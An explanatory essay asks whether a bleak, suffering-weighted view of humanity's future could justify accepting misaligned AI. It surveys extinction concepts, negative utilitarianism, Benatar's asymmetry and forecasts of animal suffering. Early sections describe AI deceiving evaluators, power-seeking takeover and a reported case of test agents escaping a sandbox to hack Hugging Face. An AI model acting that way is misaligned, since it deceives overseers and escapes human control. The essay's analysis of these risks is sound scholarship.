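# Does a bleak view of humanity's future justify accepting misaligned AI? Extinction, replacement and suffering risks

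## What extinction, replacement and misaligned AI mean here

Some philosophers, and some people who work on AI risk, think that humanity's long-run future, perhaps spanning millions of years and many planets, will probably contain more suffering than happiness could make up for. AI safety researchers try to stop powerful AI systems from killing people or taking control away from them, and they often argue that such a catastrophe would destroy a valuable future. Someone with the bleak view can't make that argument, which raises the question of why they should fear an AI that ends humanity's future.

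Defenders of the long-run future accept that the question is fair. The Global Priorities Institute, a research institute at Oxford, acknowledges in its *Summary* of a paper on our duties to the far future that anyone who expects humanity's long-term survival to be bad on balance might consider near-term extinction the lesser evil.

Answering the question requires separating how good or bad each possible future would be, how probable it is, and what anyone is morally permitted to do to bring it about. A person can think an empty world would be better than a populated one and still think it monstrous to kill anybody to create one. Writers also use "human extinction" in both a narrow and a wide sense, and an AI that killed everyone might cause extinction only in the narrow sense.

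### How an AI could kill people without malice

An AI is misaligned when it tends to behave in ways that conflict with the intentions of its developers, its users or society at large. This is roughly the definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by a large group of experts. Today's chatbots are sometimes misaligned in small ways, but the bleak argument concerns a misaligned system powerful enough to take control of the future.

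Such a system could acquire the wrong goal in at least two ways. Developers may train it on an imperfect stand-in for what they want, which researchers call goal misspecification. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which feedback on a model's answers made it better at convincing human evaluators that it was correct, without making it correct more often. The system may also learn the wrong goal from sound training, which is called goal misgeneralisation. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Getting the coin and going to that spot had earned exactly the same rewards during training, so the rewards did not favour one goal over the other.

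The danger in both mistakes comes from combining a wrong goal with great ability, and doesn't require hatred. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) retells the standard story, in which a human-level AI improves its own design until it far exceeds human abilities. It then gathers resources and heads off threats to its survival, since both help it achieve its aims, and this gives it an incentive to eliminate human beings or suppress them permanently. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a starker version from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, in which humanity could quickly become extinct because human beings consist of useful resources, such as "conveniently located atoms", and depend on many more resources nearby.

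Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, accept this mechanism only conditionally. Extra resources and continued operation could be useful to an AI system, but whether it pursues them depends on how people have built and constrained it, so a capable AI won't necessarily seek power. They also point out that extinction is much harder to explain than disaster. People live all over the planet in very different circumstances, so anyone who predicts extinction has to show why nobody could intervene, adapt or survive. People could be permanently disempowered without any disaster, by handing over one decision after another until they had no realistic way of taking them back, and they could stay alive and even prosper throughout.

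Smaller failures of control have already happened. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) lists a security incident that OpenAI and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, made public in July 2026. Agents that OpenAI was testing in an isolated software environment got onto the internet and hacked Hugging Face, and OpenAI realised this only afterwards. The incident was far short of a takeover and doesn't settle how likely one is. Greaves and MacAskill cite a 2018 survey of 352 AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk from AI was 5%, while *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* gives the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton's estimate as 50%.

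### Three outcomes and a small sum

The first outcome, H, is a human-led future, steered by humans or by descendants or machines that carry on human values. In the second, M, a misaligned AI runs the future, whether it has killed everyone or only shut people out of every important decision. Humans can also lose control without any AI gaining it, as *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues, if AI disrupts enough of what they rely on, but M does not include that case. The third outcome, E, is an empty future, in which no being can feel anything.

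E has the value zero by convention. H is "bad on balance", or net-negative, if its value is below zero, meaning that having no future at all would be better than H.

Nobody knows how H would turn out, so the comparison has to run on expected value, the average of the possible values weighted by their probabilities. Suppose H has a 60% chance of going well, worth +10, and a 40% chance of going badly, worth −20. Its expected value is

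0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = 6 − 8 = −2.

With these invented figures, the good future is more probable, but the expected value is negative because the bad future is twice as bad as the good one is good. If the bad future were valued at −10 instead of −20, the expected value would be +2. So a person can reach a bleak view by forecasting a lot of suffering, giving suffering a lot of moral weight, or both.

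The more people the future holds, the more it matters whether their lives are good or bad on average. Greaves and MacAskill think any reasonable estimate of the expected number of future beings is at least 10^24 (a trillion trillion), and they argue that this makes even a minute reduction in extinction risk enormously valuable. Their calculation assumes that people's lives will on average have significantly positive welfare. If the average is negative, the same number counts just as heavily against reducing the risk.

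If H is worth −2, E is better than H, but it does not follow that M is too. The word "ends" in the opening question obscures this, because an AI that kills humanity may go on to have a very long future of its own. In the takeover scenarios that Greaves and MacAskill discuss, the AI settles other star systems because more resources serve a wide variety of goals, even one as pointless as maximising the number of paperclips. A large workforce would also serve those goals. It might consist almost entirely of AIs, and Greaves and MacAskill see reasons to think that such beings would have moral status, in which case it matters how well or badly their lives go.

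M could therefore be worth about zero, if the machines feel nothing and no other creature that can feel is left. It could be worth more than zero if the machines flourish, or far less than −2. People who study suffering risks, which are risks of severe suffering on a scale far beyond anything that has occurred on Earth, worry mainly about the last possibility. We can't infer which of these values M would have from the fact that H is net-negative. The death of every human would not by itself produce E, because many animals can feel and some of them might outlive us.

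### What counts as human extinction

Most people take human extinction to mean that *Homo sapiens* dies out, but many who write about the far future mean something else. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) defined an existential risk as one where an adverse outcome would annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. He deliberately left the biological species out of this definition. In a later paper, quoted in Finneron-Burns's *‘Humanity’*, he defines humanity as Earth-originating intelligent life and sees no reason to think that the species concept tracks what we have reason to value.

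If an AI built on Earth killed every human being and survived, humanity in Bostrom's sense would still exist, because the AI is intelligent and comes from Earth.

Greaves and MacAskill use a stricter definition, in which "human" covers *Homo sapiens* and any descendants with at least comparable moral status, including non-biological ones. A civilisation of machines that felt nothing would presumably lack that status, but one with rich inner lives might have it. If we also counted those machines as our descendants, killing eight billion people would be an atrocity but not human extinction under this definition.

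In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagines a technologically advanced society that builds complex structures but contains no conscious beings, a passage quoted in *Unpicking Extinction*, a forum essay that surveys opinions on the subject. If intelligence doesn't require feeling, this society is still Earth-originating intelligent life, so by Bostrom's wording, oddly, humanity has not gone extinct. The society nonetheless has zero value, because it is a case of E in which the technology still operates. It counts as an existential catastrophe only under the second half of Bostrom's definition, which covers lost potential.

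In a 2023 article for Salon, Émile Torres, a philosopher who studies the ethics of extinction, distinguishes three kinds of extinction. Terminal extinction happens when our species disappears forever. Final extinction also requires that we leave no successors. Normative extinction happens when we have successors, but they lack some attribute or capacity that matters. An AI that kills everyone causes terminal extinction. Whether it also causes final or normative extinction depends on what we count as a successor and on what the AI lacks.

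Because of this ambiguity, two people may agree that we must avoid human extinction and still want opposite things. Torres (2025) points out in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics* that one may want to preserve the species, while the other would be content to see a "superior" successor replace it. AI successionists go further and regard AI as humanity's rightful heir. The wide usage isn't confined to AI enthusiasts. According to *Unpicking Extinction*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for years that AI will kill everyone, fears a universe with far fewer of the complex things that minds like ours create and value. His view does not depend on preserving biological humans.

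Finneron-Burns rejects the wide definition, but she doesn't think the survival of the species is enough for humanity to survive. She imagines a catastrophe that leaves one man and one woman alive, a virus that destroys everyone's ability to reason, and a world in which every human life is wretched. In her view, humanity does not survive in any of these cases, even though *Homo sapiens* does. She concludes that humanity consists of human bodies together with reason, culture and flourishing, so replacement by AI would end it even if the machines could do everything we can. To explain why the bodies matter, she borrows the philosopher Bernard Williams's thought that which species does science or writes music may make no difference to the cosmos, but it makes a difference to us. This won't persuade anyone who thinks kinship is a poor guide to value. Her wretched world is closer to the bleak view's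 concerns, because she writes that we might prefer extinction to such a future if flourishing is what gives humanity its value.

It is simplest to use "human extinction" to mean the end of *Homo sapiens*, and "replacement" to mean extinction, or a permanent loss of control, that leads to a civilisation of AIs. That way, the definition of "human" doesn't settle whether such a civilisation has any value.

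### Going Extinct and Being Extinct

Nearly anyone would call it terrible if an AI killed everyone, but people would give different reasons, and a bleak forecast weakens some of those reasons more than others. Torres separates Going Extinct, the process, from Being Extinct, the state that follows. One person may think extinction is bad only because of the suffering and the roughly eight billion lives cut short. Another may also count the loss of everyone who would otherwise have lived. The astronomer Carl Sagan put that number at 500 trillion if humanity lasts another ten million years.

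In 1984, the moral philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and one that kills 100%. He asked whether the difference between peace and the first war is greater than the difference between the two wars. Torres reports that most people think it is. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because only the war that kills everyone rules out all future people and whatever value their lives would have had.

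People who side with the majority here may hold an equivalence view (the label is Torres's, as are the two that follow). On this view, extinction is bad only to the extent that Going Extinct is bad. A violent AI takeover would be the worst catastrophe possible, since no other could have a higher death toll, but things would get no worse once the last person had died. If an AI persuaded people by honest argument to stop having children, and the species faded away over a century or so, an equivalence theorist would see nothing bad in it. If the AI killed everyone instantly and painlessly, whether that was bad would depend on whether death harms the person who dies.

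Parfit held a further-loss view, on which Being Extinct is bad in its own right. On this view, the AI's killing is dreadful, but the absence of people afterwards may be far worse. Even the gentle, childless ending would be a tragedy, and the Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick called a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes". Philosophers disagree about what the further loss is. Fanciullo, in *Why prevent human extinction?*, describes a recent move to ground it partly in the value of humanity itself, in addition to the welfare of future lives. This disagreement matters if the forecast is bleak. Someone who counts only future welfare, and expects it to be negative, has to treat Being Extinct as a gain, while someone who values humanity for its own sake, or its art and science, can accept the same forecast and still think that something valuable would be lost.

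Pro-extinctionists hold that Being Extinct would be better than continuing to exist. Some of them think life is bad by its nature, some point to how much misery the world happens to contain, and some care most about the harm people do to other species. Almost none of them welcome a lethal AI. The South African philosopher David Benatar, perhaps the best known, distinguishes a "killing-extinction" from a "dying-extinction" and accepts only the second, which people would bring about by choosing not to have children. Most pro-extinctionists would say that it would be very bad for an AI to kill everyone and that we should try to prevent it, even though the world would be better afterwards. A few fringe groups disagree. The Gaia Liberation Front, which regards humans as a cancer on the biosphere, has called for someone to exterminate them with engineered pathogens.

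Apart from fringe groups, people in all three camps agree that the killing itself would be very bad. They disagree about the aftermath. The pro-extinctionists have compared a world with people to a world without them, which is roughly H against E. But if the AI goes on to fill the world with new beings that can suffer, the right comparison is H against M, and preferring E to H doesn't settle it.

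## Moral views on which suffering outweighs happiness

Two people could agree on every fact about the next million years and still disagree about whether those years would be worth having, because they weigh suffering differently. Philosophers who give suffering extra weight do so in different ways. Some would take a bleak view of the future only if they expected it to go badly, while others would take that view on almost any forecast.

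Imagine a world with 90 units of happiness and 10 of suffering. Someone who counts the two equally values it at 90 − 10 = +80. If a unit of suffering counts w times as much as a unit of happiness, the value is

90 − 10w.

Suppose a world contains 90 units of happiness and 10 of suffering, and each unit of suffering counts w times as much as a unit of happiness. With w = 2, the world is worth +70. With w = 9 it is worth zero, the same as an empty future, and with w = 10 it is worth −10, so an empty future would be better. The total turns negative when w exceeds the ratio of happiness to suffering, so in a world with 99 units of happiness and 1 of suffering, w would have to exceed 99.

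### Counting only suffering

Utilitarians judge acts by their consequences for well-being. Classical utilitarians count happiness and suffering equally, while negative utilitarians give priority to suffering. Toby Ord's 2013 essay *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* traces the negative view to Karl Popper, who wrote that pleasure cannot outweigh pain and that we should seek the least avoidable suffering for all. Popper meant this as a rule of thumb for public policy. In 1958 R. N. Smart treated it as a full theory of right action, named it, and objected that anyone who followed it would have to support destroying the world.

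On the strict version, only suffering matters in itself. A world with 10 units of suffering and 90 units of happiness is worth −10, and would still be worth −10 with 90 million units of happiness. No world can score above zero. Forecasting is therefore almost unnecessary, because any realistic human-led future contains some suffering and so is worse than an empty one. The strict version also implies that a civilisation of blissful machines could never be better than one of machines that feel nothing.

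Ord objects with the case of a utopia full of love and joy, with no suffering, that is about to lose nearly all its happiness. Its people will be left with background music and potatoes, which they will mildly enjoy. A strict negative utilitarian would have no reason to prevent the loss, since neither outcome contains any suffering. Ranking worlds by suffering first, and by happiness only when the suffering is equal, would fix this case. Ord calls this view lexical negative utilitarianism. But suppose someone in the utopia pricks a thumb while smelling a rose, and thinks the scent well worth the pain. If reducing everyone to music and potatoes were the only way to prevent that pinprick, the lexical view would require it.

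Strict negative utilitarians can point out that happiness is extremely useful for preventing suffering. In a reply to Ord, the philosopher Simon Knutsson (2016) observes that someone who wanted only to minimise suffering over an 80-year life would still have good reason to keep up hobbies, read novels and listen to music. That is a fair point about actual lives, but it doesn't help with Ord's utopians, who don't suffer either way. Defenders of the strict view must either accept that nothing of moral importance is lost or deny that the utopians are any better off than the potato eaters.

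Ord also thought that no mainstream philosopher had ever supported negative utilitarianism. Knutsson shows that he was wrong, naming Thomas Metzinger, Clark Wolf, J. W. N. Watkins, and Gustaf Arrhenius and Krister Bykvist, among others. But several of them hold a milder view than strict negative utilitarianism. Arrhenius and Bykvist, for example, say that unhappiness has greater weight than happiness, so happiness still has some weight.

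### Suffering at a fixed exchange rate

Weak negative utilitarians count both happiness and suffering but give suffering more weight, setting w above 1. They need a forecast as well as a weight to reach a bleak conclusion. Someone with w = 3 would still judge the 90/10 world good overall. If the figures were reversed, even a classical utilitarian, with w = 1, would judge the world bad overall.

Ord doubts that the exchange rate means anything, because neither happiness nor suffering comes in natural units. Measuring both by their moral importance would make a unit of suffering matter exactly as much as a unit of happiness by definition, so w would always be 1. Measuring them by how much they add to or subtract from a person's own well-being allows a weight above 1, but then the weak negative utilitarian ought to stop some bargains that benefit everyone. Suppose everyone wants to accept 5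 units of suffering in return for 10 units of happiness. Each person gains 5 units of well-being, but with w = 3 the moral value of each person's bargain is 10 − 15 = −5. A similar bargain exists for any weight above 1.

Knutsson replies that the missing unit is equally a problem for classical utilitarians, who can't say that happiness and suffering count equally without a way to measure them against each other. This seems right, and it leaves weak negative utilitarianism no less coherent than classical utilitarianism. He is also sceptical of Ord's everyday examples, such as going to the gym or sprinting for a bus to reach the theatre on time. A healthy person who is out of breath may not be suffering, and exercise prevents a good deal of suffering later.

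These replies don't defeat Ord's bargain, since he can stipulate that the 5 units are real suffering and that they prevent nothing worse. How much this matters depends on the weight. With w = 1.1, the view overrides people's own judgement only in close cases. But it condemns the 90/10 world only if the weight is above 9, and if the 90 and the 10 are spread evenly, everyone in that world has nine times as much happiness as suffering. They would presumably be glad to be alive, yet a weak negative utilitarian with such a weight would have to say that it would have been better if none of them had lived.

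People may also mistake concern for the worst off for a belief in a high w. Popper contrasted a suffering person who needs help with someone "who is doing well anyway", and Ord notes that these two differ in how well off they are as well as in what we could do for them. He suggests asking whether you would rather spare a very fortunate person some minor suffering or give some happiness to someone whose life is wretched. Anyone who would choose the second, or even hesitate, cares at least partly about the worst off. Prioritarians, who give extra weight to benefits for people who are badly off, can account for this without treating suffering as special.

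### Suffering that no happiness can make up for

Lexical threshold views avoid the pinprick problem by allowing happiness to outweigh mild suffering but not the worst suffering. Whether a world is good therefore depends on how severe its suffering is, as well as on the totals. If the 10 units of suffering in our example are thousands of mild headaches, a threshold theorist can approve of the world. If they include a life of unrelieved torture, the same theorist may think the world worse than an empty one, even if it also contained 90 trillion units of happiness.

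The view gets much of its appeal from real horrors. Ord quotes the philosopher David Pearce, who thinks no amount of fun could justify Auschwitz. Ord shares the horror but distrusts the inference, partly because we can't really feel the difference between a million people and a billion. He also suspects that the word "justify" misleads us, because it suggests that a crime was acceptable, not just that later happiness outweighed the suffering.

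Ord's main objection uses a chain of suffering that runs from agony down to a pinprick, with a barely detectable difference in intensity between neighbouring levels. If suffering at each level is only finitely many times worse than at the next level down, then agony is only finitely many times worse than a pinprick. With a hundred steps, each at most doubling the badness, agony would be at most 2^100, or about 10^30, times worse. A happy year can outweigh a pinprick, so some enormous amount of happiness could outweigh the agony. To avoid this result, a threshold theorist has to say that badness jumps somewhere along the chain, that one extra pinprick can make suffering impossible for happiness to outweigh, or that happiness eventually stops adding much value.

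Knutsson thinks threshold theorists can resist Ord's argument. They need only claim that some suffering is worse than any number of certain lesser evils, not that it is "infinitely worse", and they needn't place the boundary at an exact point. Some people are bald and others aren't, even though no single hair makes the difference. Ord's chain does resemble this old puzzle, and a vague boundary would explain why nobody can say where it lies. But very little depends on whether a borderline man is bald, whereas two almost identical pains on either side of this boundary, however vague, would differ in whether a galaxy of happy people could ever make up for them.

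Knutsson also suggests putting a ceiling on the value of happiness. If happiness could never be worth more than 1 million units in total, it could outweigh 500,000 units of suffering but not 2 million, without any jump in the badness of pain. This works, but it means that a future can be worse just because it is larger. If everything in the 90/10 world were multiplied by a million, the suffering would amount to 10 million units, while the happiness would be worth at most 1 million. The larger world would be terrible even though life in it would be exactly like life in the small one. Someone who accepts the ceiling would therefore reject almost any very large future with a low but steady rate of suffering.

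### Mogensen's argument for a threshold

One can also reach a threshold view by argument instead of intuition. In *The weight of suffering*, Andreas Mogensen (2022) derives such a view from premises that many people who dislike the conclusion would accept. He doesn't endorse it, but wants to find out what we would have to give up to avoid it.

Mogensen ranks populations by the lifetime welfare of their members, with zero as the level above which a life is worth living. He concludes that a tortured life can be so bad that adding even one such life to a population makes things worse, no matter how many wonderful lives are added with it. This threshold applies to whole lives, so an hour of agony in an otherwise splendid life would not cross it.

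Three of his premises concern how "at least as good as" behaves:

- *Completeness*: of any two populations, one is at least as good as the other.
- *Transitivity*: if X is at least as good as Y, and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
- *Separability*: adding the same people to two populations doesn't change which is better.

The other two are about suffering. I will call a life "lousy" if it falls only just short of being worth living.

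- *Torture is worse*: some number of tortured lives would be worse than any number of lousy lives.
- *Good lives can always be outweighed*: however many good lives we add, and however good they are, adding enough lousy lives along with them makes the outcome worse than adding nobody.

The proof first shows that a single tortured life is worse than any number of lousy ones. Suppose it isn't. By completeness, one tortured life is at least as good as some number of lousy lives, say 1,000. By separability, we can add a second tortured life to both sides, then exchange the one on the lousy side for 1,000 more lousy lives, so two tortured lives are at least as good as 2,000 lousy ones. Repeating this shows that ten billion tortured lives are at least as good as ten trillion lousy ones. We can do the same for any number of tortured lives, which contradicts the premise that torture is worse.

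Now take any existing population, X, and any group of good lives, Y. Some number of lousy lives, n, would make the addition of Y a change for the worse. But one tortured life is worse than those n lousy lives. Using ">" for "is better than", and separability to keep X and Y fixed, this gives

X > X + Y + n lousy lives > X + Y + 1 tortured life.

By transitivity, X alone is better than X with the good lives Y and one tortured life. Since Y could be any group of good lives, no such group can make up for the tortured one.

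Mogensen thinks that we can't give up transitivity and that giving up separability has a serious drawback. Without separability, whether we should create new people could depend on how happy the ancient Egyptians were, even though we can't affect their lives. Knutsson's ceiling on happiness has this problem, because what a new happy life adds depends on how much happiness there has already been. Completeness is easier to doubt, but dropping it achieves little, because the rest of the argument still shows that some fixed number of tortured lives is too many. If that number were ten billion, and the future held 10^28 people, an estimate that Mogensen cites, one tortured life in every 10^18 would be enough to reach it.

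A critic does better to reject one of the premises about suffering. A classical utilitarian would reject the claim that enough tortured lives are worse than any number of lousy ones. Rejecting it means accepting the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion, on which ten billion people living in pure agony would be a better outcome than a large enough number of people whose lives are almost worth living. Many philosophers find this very hard to believe, though a few say they can't see what is repugnant about it. Ord's chain of small steps is a reason to accept the conclusion, since the rejected premise contains the kind of gap that he finds incredible. Mogensen's proof extends that gap from comparisons between bad lives to comparisons between bad lives and good ones.

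The critic could instead deny that lousy lives can always outweigh good ones. Mogensen describes a theory on which each life gets two scores, one for what is deep and important, such as autonomy or meaning, and one for more trivial goods and bads. We add up each score across everyone and compare the trivial totals only if the important totals are equal. If a flourishing life scores (1, 0), a lousy life (0, −1) and a tortured life (−1, 0), then two flourishing lives, one tortured life and a million lousy lives add up to (1, −1,000,000), which is better than an empty world's (0, 0). Torture is still worse than any number of lousy lives, but enough flourishing can make up for it. The drawback is that one flourishing life could justify creating a billion billion people whose lives were slightly worse than nothing.

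People sometimes support threshold views by appealing to Ursula Le Guin's story "The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas", in which a city's perfect happiness depends on keeping one child in a filthy cellar. Most citizens accept the terms, but some leave. Mogensen thinks we sympathise with those who leave because the city wrongs the child, which it could do even if its happiness outweighs her misery. Leaving doesn't help her, after all. He then imagines a child suffering in a distant country, whom Omelas could save only by destroying its own happiness. Nobody is using this child for anyone's benefit, and he no longer has the same reaction. The philosopher Jamie Mayerfeld says he still has it after a similar change to the story, so the story probably can't settle the question.

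### Benatar's asymmetry

Some people who think they give suffering special weight may really be reluctant to count the creation of happy people as a benefit. David Benatar, the pro-extinctionist who would accept only a voluntary, childless end to humanity, builds an argument on a difference between pain and pleasure that appears when we compare existing with never existing. Benatar, in *Every Conceivable Harm*, states it in four claims:

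1. It is bad when somebody feels pain.
2. It is good when somebody feels pleasure.
3. A lack of pain is good, even when no one exists to benefit from it.
4. A lack of pleasure is not bad, except when it deprives a person who exists.

Benatar argues that never existing is better than a life containing 90 units of pleasure and 10 of pain. Never existing has the advantage of avoiding the pain, but the pleasure gives existing no corresponding advantage, because nobody would miss it if the person never existed. He concludes that coming into existence is a harm, even if the life contained 90 million units of pleasure and a single pinprick. If he is right, every future person whose life includes any pain will be worse off for having been born. His view thus resembles strict negative utilitarianism about creating people, although he agrees that pleasure is good for those who exist.

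Benatar defends the asymmetry mainly by arguing that it explains four other judgments. We have a duty not to create miserable people but no duty to create happy ones. It is odd to have a child for the child's own sake, but not odd to decide against having one for the child's sake. Parents of a child who suffers can regret, for that child's sake, having created it, but nobody can regret not having a child for the sake of the happy child they might have had. And we are sad about people suffering in distant places, but we don't mourn the happy people who could have lived on uninhabited islands.

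Ben Bradley argues in *Benatar and the Logic of Betterness* (2010) that the asymmetry is incoherent. If pleasure is good and its absence is not, pleasure must be better than its absence, but Benatar denies this when the absence belongs to someone who never exists. It doesn't help to say that this absence of pleasure has no value at all because it is nobody's state, since the same would be true of the absence of pain, which then couldn't be an advantage. Nor does it help to say that pleasure and its absence are incomparable, unless there is some reason why pain and its absence can be compared.

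Campbell Brown raises a related problem. Benatar holds that we should be indifferent between never existing and a life that contains some good and nothing bad. Suppose Jemima could have either of two painless lives, one with more pleasure than the other. On Benatar's view, each is exactly as good as her never existing, which implies that the two lives are equally good, yet the one with more pleasure is surely better.

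Benatar's explanation of his terms partly answers Bradley's objection. He says that calling an absence "good" or "not bad" compares it with the life that would otherwise exist, and does not say what the absence is worth in itself. This clarifies the argument, but he is still asserting the comparison that Bradley finds incoherent, and he has not addressed the Jemima case. His best reply is still that we need the asymmetry to make sense of our other beliefs. Thaddeus Metz proposes a simpler explanation of our duties about procreation, on which we may create a life if and only if it would be worth continuing. Benatar answers that this only restates what it should explain, and that Metz does not explain why we don't mourn the missing islanders.

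This reply is weaker than it looks. Perhaps we have no duty to create happy people because duties to benefit others are limited, as many non-utilitarians believe, and not because their happiness wouldn't make the world better. It is harder to explain in this way why we don't grieve for the happy people who might have lived on an empty island. But grief may just be a response to people who exist, so it would be rash to judge how good a possible world is by whether anyone grieves for it.

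### Antifrustrationism

Fabian Fricke (2002), in *Verschiedene Versionen des negativen Utilitarismus*, examined several ways of giving pain priority over pleasure and found none satisfactory, but thought that two versions based on preferences deserved further study. The best-known view of that kind is what Christoph Fehige calls antifrustrationism. Fehige (1998), in *A Pareto Principle for Possible People*, argues that, other things being equal, having a satisfied preference is exactly as good as not having the preference at all. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Antifrustrationism* quotes him as saying, "We don't do any good by creating satisfied extra preferences." On this view, only frustrated preferences affect how good a world is, by making it worse.

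If the 90 units in our example are satisfied preferences and the 10 are frustrated ones, the world is worth −10. Satisfying those 10 as well would raise its value to zero, the same as an empty world's, and nothing could raise it further.

In Fehige's favourite example, we paint the tree nearest to the Sydney Opera House red and give Kate a pill that makes her want that tree to be red. Her wish comes true, but we don't seem to have done her any good. Alexander Dietz (2023), in *Making desires satisfied, making satisfied desires*, explains the idea with Peter Singer's image of a ledger. A new desire creates a debt, and satisfying it cancels the debt. This also explains why we should satisfy a desire that somebody already has, even one that a hypnotist implanted, since the debt already exists.

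As Dietz points out, antifrustrationism implies that even a perfectly satisfied life is no better than never having been born, and that a life with one unfulfilled wish is worse. Fehige accepts this, but most people won't. The example of Kate's tree gives them little reason to, because only the pill makes her care about the tree. Introducing a friend to a hobby she will come to love, by contrast, seems to benefit her. An antifrustrationist could reply that the hobby satisfies a desire the friend already had, such as for company or an escape from boredom. That is often true, but it would be surprising if it were true of everything that people come to love.

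### Happiness as the absence of suffering

A strict negative utilitarian can accept that joy is good for the person who feels it and still give it no moral weight. On a more radical view, happiness is good only as the absence of suffering. Epicurus thought that pleasure reaches its limit once all pain is gone, and Schopenhauer thought that happiness is only relief from want. According to tranquilism, a modern version of this view, a state of mind is as good as it can be if it contains no craving for anything to change. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Essays on Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2023) includes an essay arguing that suffering has no positive counterpart.

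On this view our example is misleading, because happiness doesn't come in positive units. The 90 units can only stand for time without suffering, which is worth zero, so the world is worth −10. Ord's utopians lose nothing when they are reduced to potatoes, provided they remain content. The view is less harsh than strict negative utilitarianism because everything that is good for people, on its account, still matters. But that account is unusual, and Ord thinks it would be crazy to say that happiness contributes nothing to well-being.

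Defenders can explain away many apparent counterexamples. Ord describes someone who is very hungry but stays to watch the end of a film, which looks like accepting suffering for the sake of pleasure. Knutsson points out that leaving might be frustrating too, in which case the viewer is only choosing the lesser discomfort. This explanation works less well for pleasures the person wasn't craving. Someone who is already content and happens to smell a rose doesn't seem to be relieving any discomfort, yet the moment seems better than the one before. The defender has to say that an unnoticed craving went away, or that the improvement is an illusion.

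### Not starting a life and ending one

Even if it would have been better not to start a life, it may not be better to end it. When we decide whether to start a life, we compare it with the person never existing. When we decide whether to end one, we compare death now with the years the person would otherwise have, which they may want very much.

Benatar's asymmetry supports having no children, but it doesn't support killing anyone. He thinks absent pleasure is bad when it deprives an existing person, and death deprives people of pleasure. A woman of thirty with 90 units of pleasure and 10 of pain ahead of her would therefore lose by dying, even if being born harmed her. Metz's principle, by contrast, implies that any life worth continuing is permissible to start.

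Strict negative utilitarians hold that only suffering counts. On this view, a painless death that prevents future suffering is an improvement unless it causes others more suffering than it prevents. Ord points out that, leaving aside effects on anyone else, your mother's death would then be roughly as good as her living on in constant bliss without any suffering. Most healthcare that saves lives would make things worse. The same follows if happiness is only the absence of suffering, because the dead don't suffer and would have had nothing positive to lose.

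Antifrustrationists are in between. Death frustrates a person's plans and their desire to go on living, which counts heavily against it. But it also prevents all the frustrations they would have had later, so antifrustrationists don't always oppose it. Dietz notes that a theory that counts only existing desires can't easily explain why death is bad for a newborn baby, or for a heartbroken lover who cares about nothing in the future.

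On Mogensen's threshold view, ending an ordinary good life gains nothing in itself, but ending all life at once could still be an improvement if somebody would otherwise live a tortured life later. Mogensen stresses, however, that the view only ranks outcomes and doesn't determine what we ought to do. The threshold might also lie at a depth of misery that nobody will ever reach.

Weak negative utilitarians use the same sum for both questions but apply it to different periods. With w = 10, it would have been better not to start a life with 90 units of happiness and 10 of suffering. But if all the suffering came in childhood, the adult has only happiness ahead, so ending the life would be a loss. Likewise, whether it would be better for a civilisation with a terrible history to end depends on the years to come.

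## Forecasts of how much suffering a human-led future would hold

Even someone who weighs happiness and suffering equally will take a bleak view of the future if they expect it to contain more suffering than happiness. That view depends on a forecast, and nobody can reliably predict what people or their descendants will be doing in a million years. Pessimists mostly extrapolate from how people treat animals now to what the same habits would do on a larger scale, while optimists mostly reason from what future people will want and how much power they will have to get it.

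### Farmed and wild animals

Human lives, taken alone, seem to be going fairly well. In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz (2018) cite surveys in which more than half the people in nearly every country call themselves happy. They acknowledge that people may overstate their happiness, and that the worst off might suffer intensely enough to outweigh everyone else's contentment. Still, they think most welfare-based views would judge total human welfare to be positive.

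Animals make the total much less clear. By Brauner and Grosse-Holz's figures, there are three or four farmed land animals and about 13 farmed fish for each person alive. Some 93% of farmed animals live on factory farms, where pigs and hens often can barely move for weeks, and chickens may spend their last two weeks in pain because they have been bred to grow too heavy for their joints. Brauner and Grosse-Holz conclude that the average farmed animal's life is probably worse than no life. Experts disagree about particular animals, though. *Compassion by the Pound* rates the lives of caged hens and pigs as bad on balance, but those of beef cattle, dairy cows and even chickens raised for meat as good.

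Factory farming might not last. Plant-based or laboratory-grown meat could become cheaper than farmed meat, and people might come to care more about animals, although meat consumption per head has risen for more than fifty years. Even if factory farms disappear, a pessimist can treat them as evidence of how people behave. Very few people want chickens to suffer, and majorities around the world tell pollsters that they care about farm animals, but people also want cheap meat, and the animals can't object. Any future being that is useful and powerless could end up in the same position.

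Wild animals are far more numerous. Brauner and Grosse-Holz give estimates of 10,000 vertebrates and between 100 million and 10 billion insects and spiders for every human. Most wild animals are small, and most small animals have very many young, nearly all of which die early. If a pair of fish produces 10,000 young and the population stays the same size, on average only two of them live to breed. Many of the others starve or get eaten within days.

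It doesn't follow that most wild lives are bad, because a newly hatched fish may feel very little, and a violent death takes up a tiny part of a longer-lived animal's life. Brauner and Grosse-Holz call the balance very unclear but potentially negative. They also modelled a future in which a civilisation like ours spreads through space and takes its animals along. The future came out positive when they weighted each creature by its number of neurons, because happy people dominated the total, but negative when they used the square root of that number, because suffering wild animals then dominated.

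A small change in the formula can flip the sign because insects are so numerous. Suppose a colonised planet had 100,000 insects per person, and a person had a million times as many neurons as an insect. If we weight by neuron count, the insects together would count for a tenth of a person. If we weight by the square root of neuron count, each insect would count for a thousandth of a person, and together they would count for 100 people. Nobody knows which formula is right, or whether either is, and the authors say that changing some of their other low-confidence assumptions could flip the sign again.

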